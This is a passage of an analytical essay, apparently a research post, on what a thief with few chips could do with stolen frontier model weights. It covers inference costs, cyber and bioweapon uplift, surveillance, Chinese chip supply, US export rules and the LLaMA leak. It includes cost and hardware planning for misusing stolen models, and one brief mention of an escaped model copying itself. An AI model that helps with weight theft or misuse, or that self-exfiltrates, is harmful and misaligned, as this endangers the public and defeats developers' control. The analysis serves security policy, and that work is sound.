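At 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute per tenfold increase in inference, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to about 25 times as much training compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). If a developer used a hundred times as much inference to reach its published test scores, a thief without the chips to do the same gets a model that performs as if it had been trained with about 1/25 of the compute.

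By the same rule, someone with an older model would need about 27 times as much inference on each task to make up for a tenfold shortfall in training.

I would not put much weight on the exact rate, because one of the two studies behind it used board games and the benefit varies widely by task. Ord expects extra inference to help most with work that takes people a long time and with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. He also warns that many methods reach a point where more inference stops helping.

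The argument also concerns how many copies of a model can run at once. After training a new model, developers can switch the training chips to inference and run a huge number of copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a thief's cluster that could have done the work of a thousand agents can do the work of only ten.

Ord's appendix shows where the costs fall. Leaving out constant factors, the computing a model uses over its lifetime is:

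total ≈ parameters × training tokens + later training + questions × parameters × tokens per answer

For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, inference overtakes the initial training in total computation after 10 billion questions if each answer takes 1,000 tokens, and after only 100 million if each takes 100,000. A thief avoids all the training but none of the inference, so theft saves a smaller share of a model's lifetime computation when more of it goes to inference.

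But the third term also depends on the number of questions, and a thief may have very few. Ord points out that a developer can spend trillions of tokens on one question before the cost rivals that of training. The thief's hundred chips can't do that, but at 20,000 tokens a second they could generate a billion tokens on a single problem in about 14 hours. An answer of 100,000 tokens would take five seconds and cost about 40 cents. A million such answers would take 58 days and cost about $400,000, compared with 14 hours and $4,000 for a million answers of ordinary length. Ord's argument therefore matters much more to a government that wants to run a stolen model across its economy than to a criminal group with one target.

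### How much of the improvement comes from inference?

In a later essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement came from training and how much from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. He credited training with the improvement that remained when both models wrote answers of the same length. He credited the rest to longer answers, which ran to as much as 30 times the original length.

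| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and all three tests favour long reasoning. The weights also contributed to the larger part of the gain, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and the ability to do so came from training. A thief gets that ability with the weights and can then choose which tasks justify the extra computing.

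Ord also argues that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's charts that 100 times as much inference brings the same gain as 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. If he is right, developers will soon find it impractical to improve models through reinforcement learning alone, and answers will have to keep getting longer.

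Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how long the burden would last. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points, and training methods have probably improved since. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, a newer one needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

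Falling costs are a good reply to Ord's worry about the economics of AI, but they help a thief much less. Much of the fall comes from new models that are smaller or reason more briefly, while a stolen model gets cheaper to run only as chips and serving software improve. To get the other savings, the thief would have to steal a newer model or use the old one to train a cheaper one.

### Did training compute level off?

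Ord presented the plateau as only one scenario, though by October 2025 he was writing that the growth of initial training had stalled. For a while the evidence supported him. OpenAI did not give GPT-5 the enormous increase in training compute that it had usually given new models, and Transformer notes that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals despite its large amount of compute.

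Total training compute has not plateaued as forecast. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and speculatively puts Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used at least 12 times as much as GPT-4. On Epoch AI's figures, growth has still averaged fivefold a year since 2020, although that average doesn't rule out a pause of several months. The total also includes reinforcement learning, so initial training may well have grown more slowly than the total. This distinction hardly affects the value of a stolen copy, because the weights contain the results of both kinds of training.

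According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips to compensate. Slower growth might bring Ord's scenario closer to the truth.

Ord's paper also describes how inference can make weights more valuable. A developer can let a model reason at great length during training, then train the next version to reach the same answers directly. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, learned this way. Its final network played at about the level of a human professional (a rating of 3,055) when it chose moves without looking ahead, and far above any human (5,185) when it searched through continuations. Someone who stole that network but lacked the computing power for the search would still have had a professional-level player, because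 thousands of rounds of earlier searching had shaped its weights. Current developers use inference both during training and afterwards, so a thief gets part of the benefit with the weights and needs computing power to get the rest.

Larger training runs also increase the number of chips a thief needs. To train a model efficiently, developers usually increase its size and its training data together. Ten times as much training compute therefore means about three times as many parameters, and each token takes about three times as much compute to produce. Scaled up this way, the example model would have about 25 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would take up more than 12 terabytes of memory, but the thief's hundred H100s have only 8.

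## Which uses need only a few chips?

Running the example model takes at least 56 H100s just to hold it in memory, however little work the thief has for it. Together they rent for about $4,000 a day. Beyond that minimum, the number of chips depends on how many tokens the job takes. Some jobs take a few million in total, while others take hundreds of trillions a day.

When a job needs a few very good answers or a modest number of long runs, the main limit on the model's side is its quality, which the stolen weights supply. For example, a weapons designer who is stuck on a problem needs one correct answer, and running a thousand more copies of the model may not help. Chips are the limit for jobs that are only worth doing millions of times over, such as analyzing camera footage for mass surveillance.

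### How much work can a hundred chips do?

*More compute, more capability*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides a rough conversion from tokens to human work. It compares the time skilled people need for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed to solve them. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work.

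The thief's hundred H100s can process about 4.3 billion tokens a day, counting both reading and writing. If an hour of skilled work takes 2 million tokens, the cluster does about 2,150 hours of work a day, equal to about 270 people working eight-hour days. This estimate is probably too low, because agents keep rereading the same files and notes, and serving software can reuse the saved results of earlier reading. If nine-tenths of the tokens were repeats that took almost no computation, the cluster would match 2,700 people. It can run about a thousand agents at once, which falls between the two estimates, so counting one agent as one worker is a fair guess for coding, though it may be a poor one for work that is harder to check.

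### From a thousand answers to a million agents

Expert advice needs the least computing power. If a weapons programme asked a thousand hard questions and the model generated 100,000 tokens for each, the cluster would answer them all in under an hour and a half.

Intelligence analysis also needs only a few chips when an agency already knows whom it is interested in. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers removed names and links from online profiles and had AI agents search the web for the people behind them. Each profile cost $1–4, so a day's rent on the thief's cluster would pay for at least 1,800 searches. Reading in bulk takes longer but is still feasible. The US Treasury's financial crime bureau receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical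 obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. At 5,000 tokens each, the hundred chips could read a year's reports in under five days.

A government would need far more chips for mass surveillance of video than of text. If 10 million people each write 1,000 tokens of messages a day, about 230 H100s could process them all. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated the cost of having AI look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras. At 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens, the cost would be about $30 billion a year. The frames would amount to 10 billion tokens a second, and the example model would need about 20 million H100s to keep up, or 13 times the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre.

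No government would use such a large model to watch cameras. Dwarkesh expects open-weight models to be good enough for the job by 2028 at the latest. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that China already has more than 600 million cameras, increasingly equipped with AI and facial recognition. A government could also have a small model watch the cameras and pass one frame in a thousand to the stolen model. For the American cameras, the stolen model would then need only about 20,000 chips.

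Almost no thief could run a commercial service on the scale of Google's. Google's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Earlier in 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, put the total for all its products at 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, more than twice the API's traffic.

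Automating much of an economy would take a similar amount of hardware or more. If a hundred H100s run a thousand agents, a million agents need 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $2.6 billion a year to rent. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million. It divides an estimate of the tokens the company's models could process in a day by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. The figure dates from October 2025 and covers only tasks that AI could already do.

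| Use | Assumed amount of work | H100s for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice to a weapons programme | 1,000 answers of 100,000 tokens | 100, for an hour and a half |
| Searching one large program for flaws | 1,000 runs | 100, for about three days |
| Reading 4 million financial reports | 5,000 tokens each | 100, for five days |
| Reading the messages of 10 million people | 10 billion tokens a day | 230 |
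| A national chatbot | 100 million people, 10,000 tokens a day each | 23,000 |
| A million agents | 20 tokens a second each | 100,000 |
| Traffic of Google's API | 32 billion tokens a minute | 1.1 million |
| One agent for each of 100 million office workers | 20 tokens a second each | 10 million |
| Watching 100 million cameras | One frame every ten seconds | 20 million |

Newer chips or a smaller model would reduce the largest chip counts, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Much of Google's traffic probably goes to models smaller than the example model. But the uses at the bottom of the table would still need thousands of times as many chips as those at the top.

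### What does it cost to find software flaws?

The best evidence on small-scale use comes from cybersecurity, where several organisations have published what their searches cost. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on a popular video library cost about $10,000. Engineers with no formal security training left the model running overnight and had a working attack in the morning.

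The same $20,000 would rent the thief's hundred chips for nearly three days. This is only a rough guide to the computing involved, because the thief's hardware may be much more or less efficient than Anthropic's.

Breaking into a network takes longer runs but not many chips. In tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. The thief's cluster could handle 86 runs of that length a day. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. A thief with a thousand chips instead of a hundred could therefore double the budget only three more times. That would help on hard targets, but much less than in proportion to the added chips.

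However, cutting the token budget too far limits models to shorter tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models in AISI's later study could reliably do cybersecurity work that takes a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they could do work that takes such a person 14 hours. A group whose chips could barely hold the model would have little memory left for long texts, so it might find the longer tasks slow or impossible.

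These published costs understate what a thief would pay to run a single job. A developer's customers share its chips and pay only for the tokens they use, but a thief has to rent enough chips for the whole model even for one job. A $20 run would cost the thief $4,000 if it were the only one that day. Stolen weights therefore suit a group with a few weeks of steady work much better than one with an occasional question.

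Skilled people may run short before chips do. When AISI searched its own systems for weaknesses, one model used less than £150 in tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. But the institute's most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise, and analysing source code took more human time than any other approach. A small criminal group running a thousand agents might have more leads than it could follow up.

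What counts as "cheap" also depends on the target. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that an operation costing $100 or even $1,000 is affordable for groups that could never have mounted one before. These groups can try many victims and accept a lot of failures. But a state trying to get into one closely guarded system can lose its chance for good if a single failed attempt alerts the defenders, so it would pay far more for a model that succeeds the first time.

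### Can a model make a novice dangerous?

Advice on biological weapons is the standard example of a harmful use that needs very little computing power. It is less clear whether the advice would help a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled test.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the second group had something close to what a thief would have. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and the staff who judged the results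 didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its members usually got further before giving up, but none of the differences in final success was statistically significant among all participants. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

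More computing power would hardly have changed this. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which the thief's cluster could process in half a minute. Participants who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The participants struggled with the practical work and often couldn't tell when the model was wrong.

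The trial still can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also simpler than a real project, and participants already had a laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than those they tested. Trained scientists might also gain more than novices did, because they can judge an answer and ask better follow-up questions. I would therefore worry more about what stolen weights could do for an existing weapons programme than for an amateur, although the trial did not test that.

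### Why not just use an open-weight model?

A small group can already legally download a capable open-weight model. It doesn't even need its own chips, because many companies host these models and charge by the token. If these models are good enough for everything the group wants to do, stolen weights add little.

The price comparison supports this objection. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The safeguards on the two Chinese models hardly hindered the attack. The cheapest model did not get as far into the simulated network, but a criminal looking for any poorly defended company could afford to run it dozens of times.

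On harder tasks, the best closed models were still well ahead in July 2026, when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The leading models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that gave full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did not do this with any of them.

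The testers also tried the models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten may be enough for a thief who can keep trying, as in the simulated network, which had no defenders. At a real bank or ministry, nine failed break-ins would probably end the operation. Stolen weights are therefore most useful for attacks on well-guarded targets. They add much less to bulk fraud or reading messages, and almost nothing to watching cameras. How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

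A large open-weight model also needs more hardware than most hobbyists have. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a Chinese company publishes a model with well over a trillion parameters and strong hacking skills. People with a desktop computer can't do much with it, but terrorists and criminal syndicates can get enough server racks to run it.

### Why would anyone steal weights?

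If the most useful small-scale jobs are in cybersecurity, we would expect interest in theft to rise as models get better at hacking. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that this was happening (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He said that China's reasons for stealing AI had been limited until recently, but that leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cyber operations.

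He added that Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. A thief who copied such a list would need hardly any chips to benefit from it, since the developer has already run the search.

The argument from secrecy is somewhat weaker than it was in April. UK AISI and CAISI report that by August, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack. A foreign government can learn a lot about a released model by paying for access, although safeguards may stop it from seeing what the model can do without them.

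Lohn called China's incentives to obtain American models mixed. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, while Chinese companies try to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. China blocks American AI services, and at the time it had not bought the American chips that the United States had recently allowed it to buy. Its leaders may fear depending on technology that the United States could cut off, or that carries its makers' views or hidden triggers. But Chinese companies have smuggled in chips worth billions of dollars, and American developers accuse them of training copies on the outputs of American models.

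With stolen weights, China would no longer have to fear being cut off, but it would still have to worry about hidden triggers in the model. Such triggers matter more in a model that reads state secrets or controls weapons than in one that searches foreign software for flaws on an isolated cluster. The uses that need few chips therefore fit most easily with China's caution.

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, lists motives for any attacker. He thinks thieves could remove a model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons development. They could also get a model before its release, which he considers most valuable if the model speeds up AI research. Activists might publish the weights on principle, and a model that had escaped its developer's control might copy itself. He expects the weights alone to reveal little about how the developer trained them.

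Banerjee does not expect thieves to make money by selling public access to the model. A state like Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model were unreleased and offered unusually good value, the developer could release it too and undercut the thief. Hardware costs support his view, because a thief with H100s would pay many times as much per token as a developer with the newest racks.

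The argument is weaker where the developer does not compete. Criminals might pay well over the market price for a model that never refuses a request or reports a user, and a few hundred chips would serve many of them. In China, where American services are unavailable, a stolen model would compete mainly with cheap domestic ones. It would also have to serve a mass market, and such a thief lacks the chips to do that.

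Banerjee also considers selling the weights themselves. He thinks another state might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the market is large. One reason is that open-weight models are close behind. The other is his assumption that only countries in the race to build advanced AI would buy, which seems too narrow. A small state with no hope of joining the race could still want a frontier model for espionage, and its data centre might well be big enough to run one.

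### What would each thief gain?

A criminal group could rent enough chips for a few weeks if it found a supplier. It could then attack companies that are too well defended for open-weight models. For ordinary fraud and extortion, it would probably do better to buy tokens for an open-weight model and avoid the fixed cost of the cluster. A group that wanted to cause mass casualties would need even less computing but would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

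Of the possible thieves, a small state has the needs that best match what a stolen model can do on few chips. With a thousand H100s, costing about $26 million a year, it could run around 10,000 agents. That would be enough to search foreign software for flaws, analyse captured documents and read the messages of a small population at the same time. Few small states could hire 10,000 capable analysts. The state would still need trained officers to decide which findings to trust and act on, and they are harder to get than the chips.

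A large state could do all of this with 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster, so a chip shortage would hardly limit its use of a stolen model for espionage or cyber operations. The state would also have good reason to keep the model secret because, as ChinaTalk's contributors point out, publishing a model with strong hacking skills would give the same skills to the government's opponents.

The state would gain much less from using the stolen model across its whole economy. Chips running the stolen model can't run a domestic model at the same time, and the stolen one may need more computing power. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about a quarter of the example model's active parameters, so the same chips can do roughly four times as much with it. A government short of chips would do best to use its own models for everyday work and save the stolen one for jobs that its own models can't do.

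## What happens to those who have strong weights but too few chips?

Nobody has yet observed a thief running a stolen frontier model, but two groups are in a similar position. Some Chinese developers own strong models but lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use them. Since 2023, people with very few chips have also been able to download capable weights for free.

### Two developers that ran short

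In mid-July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests, including a ranking for writing the visible part of websites. On 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It said "Our GPUs are feeling it", referring to graphics processing units, the chips most developers use for AI, and explained that 48 hours of demand had brought it close to the limits of its capacity.

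Existing subscribers kept their access. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, quote Moonshot as promising these customers all its available computing resources and saying it would sell more subscriptions in stages as it added capacity. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. K3 did not match those models at everything, and was well behind them in the British and American government tests of hacking ability.

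DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, restricted its free chat service four months later. From Sunday 15 November, people using its app and website had a daily quota, which some used up in less than two hours. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) describes a cap of about 40,000 Chinese characters per message and a notice that users could no longer resume conversations after seven days of inactivity. For some users, the limit was 72 hours. The app read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of long uploaded files, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026).

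DeepSeek did not formally announce any of this. Its only explanation was in the notices, where it blamed insufficient computing power. The company's status page had recorded eight incidents since October affecting either the chat service or its API.

The limits apply to the uses that take up the most chip capacity. A long conversation's key-value cache occupies memory even while the user is away. DeepSeek's best-documented model, V4-Pro, can handle texts of a million tokens, so a limit of 10,000 gives free users about a hundredth of that.

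DeepSeek's paying customers apparently kept their full service. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* quotes an industry insider who thinks the company may have to choose between training, its paid API and free chat. In the week to 15 November, one of DeepSeek's smaller models handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. That was the most of any model there and equals about 8.5 trillion tokens a day, or about 2,000 times what the thief's hundred H100s could process with the much larger example model.

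DeepSeek may also have had a commercial motive. It sold no consumer subscription, but a developer had earlier found a nearly complete quota system and references to a "coding plan" in the website's code. Some users said they would gladly pay. The eight incidents suggest that the shortage was real, but a company that plans to start charging also has a reason to make its free service less generous.

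Both companies had good models. Moonshot had enough compute to train K3, a model near the frontier, but could not keep up with demand for even a week. K3's quality made the shortage worse by attracting users. Model weights and computing power are complements, so a large state that offered a stolen model to its public would run into the same limit.

### Where do Chinese developers get their chips?

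Chip controls prevent Chinese developers from simply buying the best American hardware, so they get computing power from several sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that these sources together provided the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently reached nearly the same number by working backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models.

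| Source | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

An H100-equivalent measures only peak speed, which makes China look weaker at inference than it is. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. An H20 has 15% of the peak speed of an H100, but in the tests of DeepSeek's models it generated about 40% as many tokens as an H100, after adjusting for the models' size.

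Without the rented chips, the total is about 9% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have supplied worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and Chinese production data, similarly finds that about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China since 2022, and 72% in the United States. If we also leave out smuggled chips, Chinese companies together owned less compute at the end of 2025 than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

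Chinese manufacturers now hold more than half of their home market for AI chips, but Nvidia still dominates frontier training (Li, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to 34% and Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC (TechNode, 2026). A large share of a restricted market can still be a small number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

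Even so, Huawei can build data centres large enough to run a stolen model at scale. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, equivalent to roughly 105,000 H100s. In theory, that is enough to run a million agents on the example model.

Legal imports of American chips into China depend on both the US and Chinese governments. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, began considering licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips, and by late June ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) was reporting that Huawei and other local companies had overtaken Nvidia in China.

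Smuggling may have brought as much computing power into China as legal trade has, or more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations alone account for nearly 300,000. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The total depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody knows. Trade statistics provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

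Smuggled chips may also be worth less than legal ones. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair the hardware.

Renting chips abroad was the largest source of computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, and the least certain. Chinese companies pay to use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in South-East Asia, and control them over the internet. ChinaTalk doubts that they can do much large-scale training this way, because signals take time to travel. This delay seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the building. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in the region (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). One Singaporean operator, DayOne, earned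 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes to be ByteDance.

While developers compete for good chips, some of China's weaker chips sit idle. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between those who own computing capacity and those who need it. A count of China's chips in H100-equivalents therefore overstates the computing power a developer can use. A government with a stolen model could take the idle chips without disturbing anyone's business, but its engineers would first have to get an unfamiliar model running on hardware that local companies had already given up on.

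### The American rule on rented chips

Until November 2026 the United States controlled where its chips went but mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent them abroad. A rule that the Commerce Department filed on 16 November, and that took effect three days later, closes much of this gap. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

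Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so the threshold works out as:

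2,000 × 8 = 16,000 units per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

With 750 H100s, a company would need more than six years to train the example model, but it could run about 7,500 agents on a finished copy. The rule would therefore seriously hinder a Chinese developer that wants to train a frontier model abroad. But a user with stolen weights and a limited list of tasks could stay far below the threshold, since the thief's hundred chips are less than a seventh of it.

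The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Without one, they may be unable to import more chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because the Commerce Department does not consider them the same kind of threat.

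To curb smuggling, the rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files reports. It formally repeals a January 2025 regulation that would have put export controls on some model weights. The government had never enforced that regulation, which would have done little to prevent theft because it limited only what developers could send abroad.

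Suppliers and landlords reacted quickly. Before the rule came out, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). By 1 December it had told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk in Malaysia, which had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in nine months.

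Asian data centres are trying to sell their computing capacity in the United States, according to the head of a company that trades such capacity, quoted in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If rental prices keep falling, chips will get cheaper for everyone the rule does not cover, which could include a small state or a criminal group with a stolen model.

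It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese developers. In late November The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described them as squeezed by both the US government's restrictions on chips and American developers' restrictions on access to their models. But the rule did not cause the shortages at Moonshot and DeepSeek, which began before it took effect, when renting chips abroad was still largely legal.

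### How a secret user differs from a public service

Moonshot and DeepSeek offer their models to anyone who signs up, so they cannot control demand. An intelligence agency sets its own workload and doesn't face sudden surges from new customers. It knows roughly how many files it wants to read and networks it wants to search, and if it has too few chips, it can postpone the least important jobs.

A government can also take chips from other work. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China. One percent of them, or 18,000, could run around 180,000 agents using the example model if the hardware worked as well as H100s do. The companies that lost the chips would have to delay a training run or tighten their quotas, but a shortage that ordinary users notice every day might hardly affect the security services. Chinese agencies would probably avoid running a stolen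 American model in foreign data centres, because the operator or American investigators might discover it.

But a thief would probably get less out of the same hardware, because these developers' engineers know the models and can work on them with chipmakers.

Rationing is also common among companies that can buy any chip on the market. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting". Anthropic introduced weekly limits for paying subscribers that August. Companies ration when demand exceeds capacity at the current price, which can happen however many chips they have. We therefore can't tell from the restrictions at Moonshot and DeepSeek how much of their shortage comes from chip controls and how much from popular products that they sold cheaply or gave away.

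### What people did with the leaked LLaMA weights

Leaks and open-weight releases are closer to the case of a thief with few chips, because they give a finished model to people with little hardware. The earliest large case came in March 2023, when Meta's LLaMA models leaked about a week after the company introduced them. The models had between 7 and 65 billion parameters, and the largest had taken about a million chip-hours to train on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100.

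People without chips started using it almost immediately. By 10 March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had published free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, mainly by storing each parameter in half a byte. Another enthusiast ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. It produced roughly one token every ten seconds, so a thirty-word sentence would have taken nearly seven minutes. A few days later, Stanford researchers trained the same small model to follow instructions for less than $600, using example answers from an OpenAI model.

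At least one group with links to a military also used LLaMA. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's main research academy, had adapted the 13-billion-parameter version to handle military questions, using only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. It is not clear whether they got the weights from the leak.

The leaked models were so small that hardware hardly held anyone back, but their quality limited what people could do with them. Less than two weeks after the leak, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable and available to anyone who paid. There is little public evidence that the leaked weights led to serious harm, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what would happen with a frontier model of 2026, which can find unknown flaws in widely used software.

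### Larger models that fewer people can run

Since then, the best open-weight models have grown much faster than the computers people have at home. The table shows the hardware needed to hold each model at half a byte per parameter. The figures for the three largest are in whole servers of eight H100s and allow some memory for the text the model is working on.

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Smallest hardware | Rent per day |
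|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | A laptop | None |
| LLaMA, largest | 65 billion | 33 GB | 1 H100 | $70 |
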